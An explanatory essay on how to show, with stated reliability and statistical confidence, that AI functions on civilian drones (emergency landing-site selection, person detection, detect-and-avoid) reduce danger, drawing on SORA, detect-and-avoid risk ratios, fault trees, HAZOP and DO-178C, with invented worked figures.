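# Showing that AI on a drone reduces danger at a stated level of confidence

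## What AI does for drone safety and what the claim says

Civilian drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles, deliver parcels, inspect mines and buildings, and search for missing people. Many fly where a crash could kill someone, and their makers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help prevent this by finding other aircraft, detecting people, or selecting a place to land in an emergency. Safety engineers call any function or measure that makes harm less likely or less severe a mitigation. Before an operator or a regulator can rely on a mitigation, someone has to show how often it works and how good the evidence for that figure is. Proma, Hodge and Alexander, computer scientists at the University of York, wrote in *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone* (2024) that present methods cannot show this convincingly for AI on drones.

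*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses a drone that carries a defibrillator across a town. The drone is about one metre across, weighs 7 kg and flies at about 120 metres. If it falls from that height, it hits the ground at 48.5 metres per second. If it starts to lose power, it can still steer for a short while but cannot fly home, so it has to land somewhere in the town, and a neural network that processes the camera image has to pick a spot without people. If it loses power completely, it can no longer steer to a chosen spot, and the last resort in the paper's design is to stop the motors and open a parachute. The hazard, meaning the condition that can lead to harm, is a drone descending over a street without the power to fly on. The mitigation is the network's choice of landing spot, and each occasion that calls for it is a demand.

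A drone must avoid busy roads as well as people on foot. Guerin and colleagues graded the severity of possible outcomes from 1 to 5. They gave striking a person a 4 and causing a road accident a 5, since the accident may kill several people. A parachute lowers the grade for striking a person to 2, but it doesn't lower the grade for a road accident, because a drone that drifts gently onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash.

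### Three jobs for learned software

Software that selects an emergency landing site usually takes an image from a downward-facing camera and outputs a point on the ground. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in between. A network assigns every pixel to a class such as grass, pavement, car or person. The software turns each class into a risk number, from 0 for grass to 4 for vehicles and pedestrians, and keeps the highest number so far for each patch of ground, so a traffic lane stays marked as dangerous after the car has driven on. It then computes a weighted sum of risk and distance for every point in view and steers the drone towards the point with the lowest sum.

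The error that matters most here is labelling a dangerous patch as safe. Labelling a good lawn as dangerous uses up time, which a drone with a failing battery may not have. In four urban scenes, with 100 trials for each set-up, de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues found that 90 to 100% of landings ended on a spot with nothing high-risk within half a metre, compared with 45 to 86% for spots picked at random. These figures are encouraging, but they come from an emulated aircraft moving through recorded aerial video rather than from real flights. The same network also both selected the spots and scored them. The researchers checked that weakness on one video with hand-made labels, and the success rate was 98% with either scoring method.

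Person detection draws a box around each person in a camera image, usually with a score. The flight software uses the boxes to slow the drone, keep it away from people or delay a landing. In the York test scenario, a person stands on the landing area and the controller has three seconds to stop the drone. The most important error is missing a person, and a late detection may be as bad as a miss because the drone keeps moving.

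Detect and avoid is the function that finds other aircraft and steers clear of them. It takes input from cameras, radar or radio signals, and outputs the other aircraft's position and, where necessary, an avoiding manoeuvre. For its drone delivery service, Prime Air, Amazon has described using stereo vision to detect static objects such as chimneys, and machine learning to detect moving ones such as a paraglider or a helicopter. Its current drone, the MK30, uses trained algorithms to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. The dangerous failure is detecting an aircraft too late for the manoeuvre to work, or not at all. False alarms can also cause harm, because a needless swerve can put the drone on course for something else.

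Accidents do not always show whether such a function failed. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Workers had put the crane up that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon told the press that its internal review found no issue with the drones or their technology, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. Whether that verdict is fair depends on what the obstacle detection was specified to do about a new crane.

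### Why a learned component has no complete specification

Older landing software followed rules that an engineer could read and check line by line against a requirement. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes early methods that searched the image for a painted "H" or a barcode, and a later one that built a height map and looked for flat patches.

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Usually, people label a few hundred or many thousand images, and a training program adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody writes down which arrangements of pixels count as a person, because nobody could list them all. Guerin and colleagues apply this to landing sites and conclude that, without a rigorous specification of what the model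 should do, engineers' normal design checks cannot by themselves establish that it is safe.

In their own prototype, the training examples took the place of the missing specification. The safety requirement was to keep away from busy roads. The training set, 300 aerial images with eight classes of label, had no class for a busy road, so the team treated every pixel of road or car as forbidden. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues, by contrast, count an empty stretch of road as a valid place to land. Both networks could perform exactly as intended, and one would still send the drone to a place that the other team rules out. As Guerin and colleagues complain, there is no agreed definition of a safe landing spot.

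If examples serve as the specification, good performance on them is evidence only about similar conditions. A difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those in flight is called distribution shift, and its effects can be large. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two well-known object detectors, which do well on ground-level photographs, lost 50% and 30% of their performance on aerial images. Guerin and colleagues gave their network a single picture taken at sunset, from a different height than the training images, and judged by eye that the network plainly failed to mark the roads.

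The most extreme figures come from tests in darkness. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) dimmed the images in two search-and-rescue datasets to about 4% of their original light. Recall, the share of people present that a detector finds, fell to zero for all three detectors tested. In 300 real night images, 2 of 759 people were detected. Further training on moderately dark images improved detection slightly on the dimmed images but not on the real ones. This preprint by two high-school students deserves some caution, but a collapse in near-darkness is unsurprising for detectors trained on daylight images.

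Engineers can rule out flying such a detector at night by writing that limit into its operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, light, weather and traffic in which a function is meant to work. Such limits are less effective for an emergency function, because whatever causes the emergency may also change the camera image. Amazon lists sudden high winds and dusty conditions among the events that can trigger an unplanned landing, and dust can also spoil the image. Emergencies may therefore cluster in the conditions that the training data cover worst.

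### Reliability, confidence and assurance

Reliability is one of three ideas that are easily confused in discussions of whether such a component is good enough. It is the probability that a function does its job over a stated number of demands or hours in stated conditions. It is a property of the component and its surroundings, whether or not anyone has measured it. For a landing-site network, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the share of demands on which the network fails.

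We can learn little about that share from flying hours. Amazon reports more than 6,300 test flights of the MK30 over 1,070 hours, but a flight on which nothing goes wrong puts no demand on the emergency landing function. There was a real demand on 14 October 2025, when a drone made an unplanned landing on a pavement. Amazon told DroneXL (2025) that the perception system had worked as designed, which gives one success, but a reliability figure requires a count of all the demands, including those that ended badly. The figure also matters more as fleets grow. At almost 6,000 deliveries a day, the number Amazon gave in CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*, a demand that arose on one flight in 10,000 would occur about every two days.

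In some of the scenes tested by de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues, all 100 landings succeeded, but the system may still fail there sometimes. A system that fails on 1% of demands has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 independent trials without a failure. Statisticians therefore calculate a bound from the trial data, such as "at most 3% of demands fail", and give it a confidence level. A level of 95% means that the method used to calculate the bound gives a correct one 95% of the time. The bound and its confidence level do not apply to demands from conditions that the trials left out.

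Assurance is the evidence and checking behind a safety claim. Regulators usually grade it in levels and attach no probability to them. SORA, the risk assessment method for medium-risk drone flights in Europe and elsewhere, has three levels for the mitigation that Guerin and colleagues examined. At the lowest level, the applicant only has to declare the mitigation adequate. The middle level requires supporting evidence such as tests, and the highest requires a competent third party to validate the claim.

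Reliability, statistical confidence and assurance can each be high while another is low. A network that nobody has examined may be extremely reliable. If a network fails a thousand of ten thousand trials, we can conclude with high statistical confidence that it is unreliable. An outside auditor may check every document and confirm a success rate of 90%, which gives high assurance of a figure that may be far too low. The terms are easy to confuse because Guerin and colleagues explain assurance as the confidence one has in a mitigation, using "confidence" in its everyday sense rather than its statistical one.

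### The York claim

Proma and her colleagues write that current safety engineering methods for drones "cannot demonstrate convincingly" that AI makes unsafe situations less dangerous "with a specified level of confidence and reliability". They don't define "confidence" or "reliability", and they don't specify a level. They probably mean that nobody can give a reliability figure for an AI mitigation, state the statistical confidence in that figure, and defend both.

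The researchers study a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite navigation and may share a tunnel with workers. *ASUMI*, by Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues, describes a related York project in which a drone that loses its signal in a mine has to retrace its path and land by itself. It lists three hazards of that manoeuvre: damage to an object the drone flies too close to, damage to the drone, and a fire or explosion. For the new work, the researchers built two mock mines in a laboratory and scanned them to make simulated copies, one for training the navigation software and the other for testing it.

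The 2024 paper by Proma, a first-year doctoral student, and her colleagues is a research plan. It concerns situation coverage, which is the share of a defined set of operating situations that a test campaign has exercised. They ask how to define this coverage, how to measure it for existing tests, and how to generate new tests that raise it. They propose to simulate flights and reduce each one to a graph showing where people and objects are. They would then monitor the graphs for breaches of the safety rules, measure coverage, generate missing situations, and turn those back into concrete test flights. The timetable called for a basic set of tests by the end of 2024 and a finished doctorate by the end of 2026. The work has since produced a test framework called SCALOFT.

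None of this demonstrates the claim. It appears in the abstract without a citation, and no experiment or argument in the paper addresses it. The closest passage in the body makes a different criticism, that existing methods look at components and adapt poorly to whole systems. Even if every step of the plan succeeded, the gap would remain, because a campaign can cover all its defined situations and still leave the probability of failure unknown.

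Other researchers share this view. *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, calls it an open question how to assess failure rates for learned components in aircraft, and notes that risk analysis in aviation relies heavily on such rates. But this too is a statement of the problem by people who work on it. The claim may well be right, but it is very general. It covers every current method and every level one might specify, and a success rate of 90% is much easier to show than a rate of one failure in a million demands. The claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each level and method.

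### How to test it

Hodge and colleagues began their safety case for the mine drone with the hazards and derived the safety requirements from them, which is a sensible start here as well. Someone testing the York claim would first replace "a specified level" with figures for the largest acceptable probability of failure on demand and the statistical confidence, and state the operational design domain in which both must hold. They would then apply conventional safety analysis and software assurance to the learned component and note what those methods cannot establish.

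The target then determines how many demands a test campaign must complete without a failure, which may be more than anyone can fly. In that case, simulation and carefully chosen test situations may make up some of the difference, if the simulated failures resemble real ones. Statistical guarantees from machine learning and mathematical proofs about a neural network give other kinds of bounds, each with its own assumptions, and the tester has to check whether those assumptions hold in a real emergency.

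If the network alone cannot meet the target, adding a run-time monitor with a fallback such as a parachute might make it achievable, but the figures then have to describe the combined system. Only then is there enough material for a safety case, the structured argument that a regulator will judge. Once the drone is in service, flight records provide a test of this argument, and every software update requires checking how much of the old evidence still applies.

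## Stating the claim as a number

Nobody can test the statement "the AI makes emergency landings safer". Almost any result would fit it, and it leaves open what the landings are safer than. To make it testable, an engineer has to fix the hazard, the demand, the operational design domain, the largest acceptable probability of failure on demand and the statistical confidence. A claim of improvement also needs a baseline, which is how often people come to harm without the mitigation. For a drone over a town, with invented figures, the claim might read:

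> The drone strikes a person in at most 1 in 500 landings guided by the network, compared with 1 in 50 unguided landings. These rates apply when the drone is losing power but can still steer, in daylight and dry weather, over districts with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The test results support the limit of 1 in 500 with 95% confidence.

A test campaign could prove this claim wrong. In a real application, the figures need justification. Drone regulation offers two starting points: SORA for people on the ground and the risk ratio for other aircraft.

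### From a planned flight to a SAIL

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025. The method starts from a limit on harm to people who have no part in the flight, intended to keep drones from putting them at greater risk than crewed aviation does. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the limit on the ground at fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the limit is one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mostly by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft.

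An applicant works through ten steps. The first is to describe the operation, and the second is to look up its intrinsic ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10, in a table of drone sizes, speeds and population densities. The applicant uses the highest density anywhere under the flight area and its safety buffer. For a drone up to one metre across with a top speed of up to 25 metres per second, the class is 2 for densities under 5 people per square kilometre, 5 for densities under 5,000, and 6 for densities under 50,000. In this range, each extra point means about ten times as many people at risk.

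In the third step, the applicant can subtract points for mitigations. The number of points subtracted for each mitigation depends on its robustness, a grade that combines its effect with how thoroughly that effect has been checked.

| Mitigation | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering: most people are indoors | −1 | −2 | not available |
| Limits on the time and place of flight | not available | −1 | −2 |
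| Ground observation: spotting people and flying around them | −1 | not available | not available |
| Reducing the effects of impact, for example with a parachute | not available | −1 | −2 |

One point corresponds to a risk reduction of about 90%, and two points to about 99%. An applicant cannot combine all the credits. For example, medium sheltering cannot be combined with limits on time and place, because both may count the same empty streets at night. If the final class is still above 7, the operation is too risky for SORA, and the applicant has to change it or seek full certification.

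No row clearly covers a network that picks an emergency landing spot. Ground observation comes closest, since EASA allows a system that detects people from a camera on the drone. But that row is about flying around people during the operation, it is worth one point at most, and its criterion for cameras is "reliable detection", without a figure. The impact row covers how hard the drone hits and how large an area it endangers, not where it comes down. An applicant could ask the authority to accept a further mitigation. EASA also lets applicants claim more points than the table shows if they demonstrate the matching orders of magnitude at high robustness. Either way, the applicant would probably have to use the network's own test results to argue for a tenfold or hundredfold reduction.

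Steps four to six deal with other aircraft. A decision tree assigns the airspace to one of four air risk classes, from class a, where crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding them, to class d, where they are common. The class depends on altitude, air traffic control, nearby airports and whether the land below is urban. The applicant can lower it by flying at quieter times or, in most cases, by keeping the drone in the pilot's sight. For flights out of sight, the resulting class determines how strict the detect-and-avoid requirements are.

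The seventh step combines the two classes into a SAIL. With air risk class b, a final ground risk class of 4 gives SAIL III and 5 gives SAIL IV. Every operation in air risk class c is at least SAIL IV, and every operation in class d is SAIL VI. The SAIL determines how strictly the applicant must meet 17 safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, crew training and system design. The remaining steps cover keeping the drone inside its planned area and assembling the evidence.

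EASA attaches rates to its SAIL requirements, although it states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". The design objective is fewer than one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours at SAIL IV, per 100,000 at SAIL V and per million at SAIL VI. A comment on SAIL III implies about one loss per 1,000 hours. If a mitigation lowers the ground risk class by one point, from 5 to 4, and the operation moves from SAIL IV to SAIL III, the operator is allowed to lose control about ten times as often, because each loss is assumed to be ten times less likely to kill someone. If the mitigation does nothing, the expected number of deaths could be ten times the intended limit.

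### Robustness and statistical confidence

Robustness combines assurance with integrity, which is how much the mitigation reduces the risk. Its grade is the lower of the two, so a parachute with high integrity and low assurance has low robustness.

The lowest of SORA's three assurance levels relies on the applicant's declaration, but the authority may still ask for evidence. At the medium level, the applicant normally submits supporting evidence, unless they follow a method EASA has published. At the highest level, the authority or a body it designates does an outside check. The criteria for individual mitigations can differ from this general scheme. Each national authority may set its own criteria for cameras used in ground observation.

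None of these levels amounts to statistical confidence. For example, under the criteria for reducing the effects of impact, medium integrity requires about 90% less risk, and medium assurance requires evidence from sources such as testing, simulation, design review or operational experience. The general criterion specifies neither a number of trials nor a confidence level. If one manufacturer tested a parachute 20 times and another tested the same model 2,000 times, both without a failure, their evidence would differ greatly in strength. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be almost 14% after the 20 trials, which is too high for a 90% reduction, but no more than about 0.15% after the 2,000. A careful reviewer would notice this, but the criterion itself does not distinguish between the two cases.

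A claim needs both a confidence level and a level of assurance. Statistical confidence accounts only for chance in the trials that took place, which high assurance doesn't address. Assurance addresses other problems. For example, a reviewer may discover that the manufacturer tested an older version of the parachute or left out the trials in strong wind.

Regulators can also change how much evidence they require. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes SORA 2.5 implementation guidance*, the president of the Joint European Drone Associations said that SORA 2.5 requires less evidence for most SAIL II flights within the pilot's sight. That may be sensible for low-risk flights, but it doesn't change what a given set of trials can show. SORA can supply the size of the reduction, tenfold or hundredfold, but the applicant and the authority have to agree on the confidence level.

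### The risk ratio for detect and avoid

For other aircraft, engineers have a numerical measure that SORA's air risk classes lack. The risk ratio compares the same set of encounters with and without the avoidance system:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A ratio of 0.30 means that the system removes 70% of the risk, and a ratio of 0.10 means a tenfold reduction. Engineers count near collisions so they can simulate each aircraft as a point and ignore its exact shape. A near collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the chance that such an event is an actual collision below 0.1.

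The risk ratio differs from a probability of failure on demand because it also includes near collisions that the system causes. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision if the drone flies straight on. With the system, 250 of these remain, and its badly chosen manoeuvres cause 50 new ones. The risk ratio is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30, although the system failed in only 25% of the encounters that needed it. A count of missed detections alone would leave out the harm from false alarms.

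The main standard for small drones is F3442, from the standards organisation ASTM International. Its 2020 edition limits the ratio to 0.18 for encounters with cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position, and 0.30 for encounters with aircraft that do not. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) compares the first figure with the International Civil Aviation Organization's figures for collision avoidance systems on crewed aircraft, which are 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 if it has one. The current edition of F3442 is F3442-25, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), but its public summary contains no ratios. Anyone who cites 0.18 or 0.30 should therefore name the 2020 edition and check the full text of the current one. The ratios may also change, because ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25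 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a project that began in July 2025, includes a review of them.

One reason for the review is disagreement about what counts as safe enough. In the formula, the baseline is a drone that takes no avoiding action. But crewed aircraft in the same airspace have pilots who look out for each other, and regulators want drones to be at least as safe as that. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulated encounters between two such pilots. Their model gives the rate λ at which a pilot spots another aircraft:

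λ = β · (A / r²) · exp(−2.996 r / R)

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r its distance, R the visibility and β the pilot's effectiveness at searching, which researchers estimate from flight tests. Doubling the distance cuts the rate to less than a quarter. The simulated pilots also knew the exact position and speed of any aircraft they had spotted, so the researchers expect their results to overstate how well human pilots perform. They accept this because overestimating human performance leads to stricter requirements for drones.

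ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, updated the model with flight tests of 137 pilots. The researchers reasonably argue that a small drone has to match the combined performance of two pilots, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft usually can't see it and so can't help avoid a collision.

A risk ratio also depends on the encounters in the set and on the manoeuvre that follows detection. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a manoeuvre for Amazon's delivery drones. Cameras measure another aircraft's direction accurately but its distance poorly, and they detect it reliably only within a kilometre, which leaves a few seconds to act. The first method steers away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to pass, and the second steers away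 from the whole plane in which it could plausibly pass, given the uncertain distance. In simulated near-collisions with crewed aircraft, the second method had a substantially lower risk ratio. Because the ratio reflects both detection and manoeuvre, an engineer cannot attribute it to the neural network alone.

The scope of F3442-25 is much like an operational design domain. It covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots and encounter crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It excludes SORA's air risk class d, as well as birds, terrain and obstacles, so a drone could meet the standard and still hit a crane like the one in Tolleson.

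### An emergency landing with invented figures

The same reasoning applies to a landing-site network. Suppose that an unguided emergency landing over a suburb strikes a person once in 50 demands. A tenfold reduction means at most 1 strike in 500, and a hundredfold reduction at most 1 in 5,000. These match the approximate sizes of one and two points of credit in SORA. The targets change with the baseline, as these invented figures show:

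| Place | Unguided landing | Tenfold reduction | Hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Suburb | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Crowded market | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

A network that strikes a person on 1 in 500 demands reduces the risk a hundredfold over the market and tenfold over the suburb. Over farmland it doubles the risk, so the operator would do better to switch it off. A limit that is ten times lower also requires roughly ten times as many test landings without a strike.

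Whether a tenfold reduction is enough depends on how often the drone has to land in an emergency. Every strike is assumed here to be fatal, which is close to SORA's assumption. If an emergency arises once in 10,000 flight hours, unguided landings over the suburb would kill two people per million hours, twice SORA's limit of one. A tenfold reduction would cut this to 0.2. If an emergency arises once in 1,000 hours, unguided landings would kill 20 people per million hours, and a tenfold reduction would still leave two. The operator would then need at least a twentyfold reduction, or a more reliable drone.

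The baseline is also an estimate. If the true rate for unguided landings is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 50, a network that achieves 1 in 500 reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.5. An applicant who claims a tenfold reduction therefore needs a bound on both rates. If each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence that both are correct could be as low as 90%. It is simpler to claim the absolute limit of 1 in 500 and present the baseline separately, as the reason for choosing that limit.

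Tests must not strike real people, so engineers have to count a substitute event, such as a touchdown within two metres of a person. If one in four of these touchdowns would strike someone, a limit of 1 strike in 500 allows 1 such touchdown in 125. The applicant also needs evidence for the "one in four", just as aviation researchers need an estimate of how many near collisions end in actual collisions.

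### Common errors

Developers often report accuracy per image, but the claim is about landings. Suppose that a detector finds a person in 99% of images, the drone takes 20 images on the way down, and misses are independent. If one miss is enough to misdirect the drone, about 18% of landings with a person present go wrong. If the drone is misdirected only when the detector misses the person in all 20 images, almost no landings go wrong. Real misses are seldom independent, because someone in deep shadow tends to stay there from one image to the next. Accuracy per pixel is even less informative, because where people fill less than 1% of the picture, a network can label 99% of pixels correctly and miss everyone. In their trials, de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues counted whole landings, which are a more suitable unit.

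A claim that doesn't define what counts as a demand can hide most of the failures. Suppose there are 1,000 emergencies over the suburb. In 200 of them, the network finds no acceptable spot and the drone lands unguided. In the other 800, the network guides the drone, which strikes one person in total. A developer who counts only guided landings reports 1 strike in 800, within the limit of 1 in 500. But the drone would strike about four more people in the 200 unguided landings, bringing the total to about 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. Every emergency should therefore count as a demand, whether or not the network finds a landing spot.

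Without a baseline, a high success rate may not show that a network reduces danger. Over the suburb, an unguided drone avoids people on 98% of landings, so a network with the same rate makes landing there no safer. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues included a baseline by comparing their system with landing spots picked at random.

Finally, a developer can draw the operational design domain to fit the test data. If the network fails at dusk, removing dusk from the domain improves the failure rate without changing the software. This is legitimate if the drone then stays on the ground at dusk. *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation* points out that the operating limits in a SORA application resemble an operational design domain, so the two can be made to agree. But if the drone still flies at dusk, the failures still happen and are just not counted. Suppose that 10% of emergencies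 over the suburb fall outside the domain and end in unguided landings with the usual risk. Even a network that never fails inside the domain could then reduce the overall risk at most tenfold. It is safer to derive the domain from the planned flights, including the conditions likely in an emergency, before collecting the test data.

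## Applying conventional safety analysis and software assurance

Aviation engineers have methods for working out how a function can fail and what happens when it does. They start with the function as a whole, move down to its parts and the causes of failure, and then examine the software. The early steps are fairly easy to apply to a landing-site network, but difficulties arise when a method requires engineers to know how often the network errs, or why.

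### Functional hazard assessment

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade the severity of each outcome. An emergency landing function, for example, can fail by offering no landing spot, a dangerous one, or a good one too late for the drone to reach it. For the defibrillator drone, Guerin and colleagues started from fourteen categories of drone hazard, such as loss of control and lost communication, and derived five outcomes on the ground. These were injuries to people, road accidents, a fire after the crash (severity 3), a collision with infrastructure such as a power line (severity 3), and damage to a parked vehicle (severity 2).

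The assessment also shows when the drone needs the emergency landing function. In the assessed design, the drone hovers if an external service drops out briefly. If it loses communication for good but can still navigate, it returns to base. It uses the emergency landing function only when it can no longer navigate but can still control its path. A tester can use this sequence to identify which events count as demands. The assessment also yields safety requirements. For example, a landing spot must be far enough from any road to allow for parachute drift.

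None of this depends on how the engineers build the function. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about ARP4754A, the main aviation standard for whole systems. The standard's objectives treat the system as a black box, so engineers can meet them for a learned component with their usual methods. But the result is a list of severities and requirements, with no estimate of how often the network will choose a spot that violates those requirements.

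### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list every part of the drone, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the drone and how anyone would notice it. For example, a camera cable can come loose, or the image sensor can freeze on its last picture. For many such parts, the manufacturer has failure rates from tests or service records. The method also works for the computer that runs the network, where a memory fault can corrupt one of the network's weights and a checksum can detect the error.

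The method works best when danger comes from a part that has stopped working properly. Guerin and colleagues' network failed to mark the roads at sunset, which could happen with every part of the system working. An engineer can add a row for "network marks a road as safe" and easily fill in the effect, but the cause would be something like "image too different from the training images", which has no known rate and which no inspection before take-off would find.

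Hand-written software can also fail even when no component has broken. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 flights with PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance program that does not use a neural network. They show four flights that differ only slightly in the position of one obstacle. The drone passed safely in two, flew too close in the third and crashed in the fourth.

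### HAZOP guidewords

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is better suited to such errors because it looks for departures from what the designers intended, whether or not anything breaks. It comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts divides the system into elements, such as the flow of images from the camera to the network, and applies a fixed set of guidewords to each. Applied to the output of a landing-site network, they might produce this:

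| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The network marks no ground as safe | The drone lands unguided |
| More | The network marks too much ground as safe, including an occupied pavement | The drone lands on someone |
| Less | The network marks only a few small patches as safe | The drone loses power while searching |
| Late | The network finds a spot after the drone has descended too far | The drone comes down short of the spot |
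| Other than | The network takes a flat roof for a lawn | The drone hits the building or falls off it |

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock. The usual guidewords worked for the vehicle as a whole. For example, applying "no" to the camera data showed that missing data could lead to an erratic course, and the researchers proposed acoustic guidance as a backup.

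They then added two levels of analysis, one for how people develop the network and one for its internal structure, along with new guidewords such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". At the development level, they found causes that wouldn't appear in a list of parts, such as people mislabelling training images or an attacker contaminating the data. The results for the network's internals are much less useful. For example, one entry lists too few layers as a cause of wrong outputs and more layers as the remedy. That may be good advice, but it doesn't identify the images on which the network will fail.

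Qi and colleagues describe the existing guidewords as unproven for machine learning, and a single case study cannot show that their extended set is complete. The method also doesn't supply rates. One remedy they propose for labelling errors is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but they give no value for X. They also sketch a way to link causes and remedies with probabilities, but the figures are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experts.

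### A fault tree with one figure missing

A fault tree starts from the harmful event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and engineers add the probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together, so engineers multiply the probability of the first cause by the probability of the second given that the first has occurred, and so on. The tree below uses invented figures for one emergency over the suburb from the earlier example, where 1 in 50 unguided landings strikes a person.

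```
Drone strikes a person                        0.0002 + 0.25p
 OR
 |-- Unguided landing strikes a person        0.0002
 |    AND
 |    |-- Drone lands unguided                0.01
 |    |    OR
 |    |    |-- Camera fails                   0.004
 |    |    |-- Computer fails                 0.001
 |    |    |-- Power runs out too early       0.005
 |    |-- Drone then hits someone             0.02
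 |
 |-- Guided landing strikes a person          0.25p
      AND
      |-- Network guides the drone to within
      |   two metres of a person              p = ?
      |-- Drone then hits that person         0.25
```

The figures for the camera, the computer and the power supply can come from tests of those parts. There is no comparable source for p, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Value of p | Landings that strike a person |
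|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 in 140 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 370 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 40 |

If p is 1 in 10, the drone is more dangerous with the network than without it. If p is 1 in 140, the drone just meets the limit of 1 strike in 500. From there, doubling p would raise the strike rate to about 1 in 265, while doubling all three hardware figures would raise it only to about 1 in 460. The tree also shows that a hundredfold reduction, to 1 strike in 5,000, would require a perfect network, because unguided landings after hardware failures alone cause strikes at that rate.

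Engineers can also work through such a tree in reverse, starting from a tolerable figure at the top and calculating how much each component may contribute. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, recommend this for learned components, using a HAZOP to identify the events. Here, the method limits p to about 1 in 140. Developers can use that limit as a requirement, but they still need evidence that the network meets it.

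For the evidence, Dong and colleagues define the probability that a network misclassifies a random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input such as an image, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, describes how likely each input is in use. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network misclassifies. Calculating it requires knowing which inputs those are and how often the drone will encounter them.

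Dong and colleagues demonstrate an estimate on a toy problem in which each input is a point in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and weight it by how often inputs fall there. This assumes that their data represent the operational profile. A camera image has thousands or millions of pixel values instead of two coordinates, so there are too many cells to check, and any estimate has to rely on a sample. The operational profile for an emergency landing is also hard to know, because few people have images from real emergencies. And λ is a rate per image, while the fault tree needs a rate per landing.

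### Software assurance under DO-178C

If nobody can calculate p, careful development might still justify trust in the network. The main standard for this in civil aviation is DO-178C, which assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developers have to meet. Khatiri and colleagues point out that rules for small drones typically require less thorough safety assessment than those for traditional aviation. DO-178C is still a good test of what software assurance can establish.

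The central idea of conventional software assurance is traceability. Developers break each high-level requirement down into low-level ones that a programmer can implement directly. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. For hand-written landing software, a requirement might be to reject any ground steeper than 10 degrees. A reviewer can find the line that compares the slope with 10, and a tester can try slopes of 9, 10 and 11 degrees. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements to find any code that serves none.

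A learned component might be required to reject any ground with a person on it. The low-level requirements would then have to specify what a person looks like in every image, which nobody can write down. There is also no particular group of weights that implements a case such as "person under an umbrella". Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace a network's weights to specific functions.

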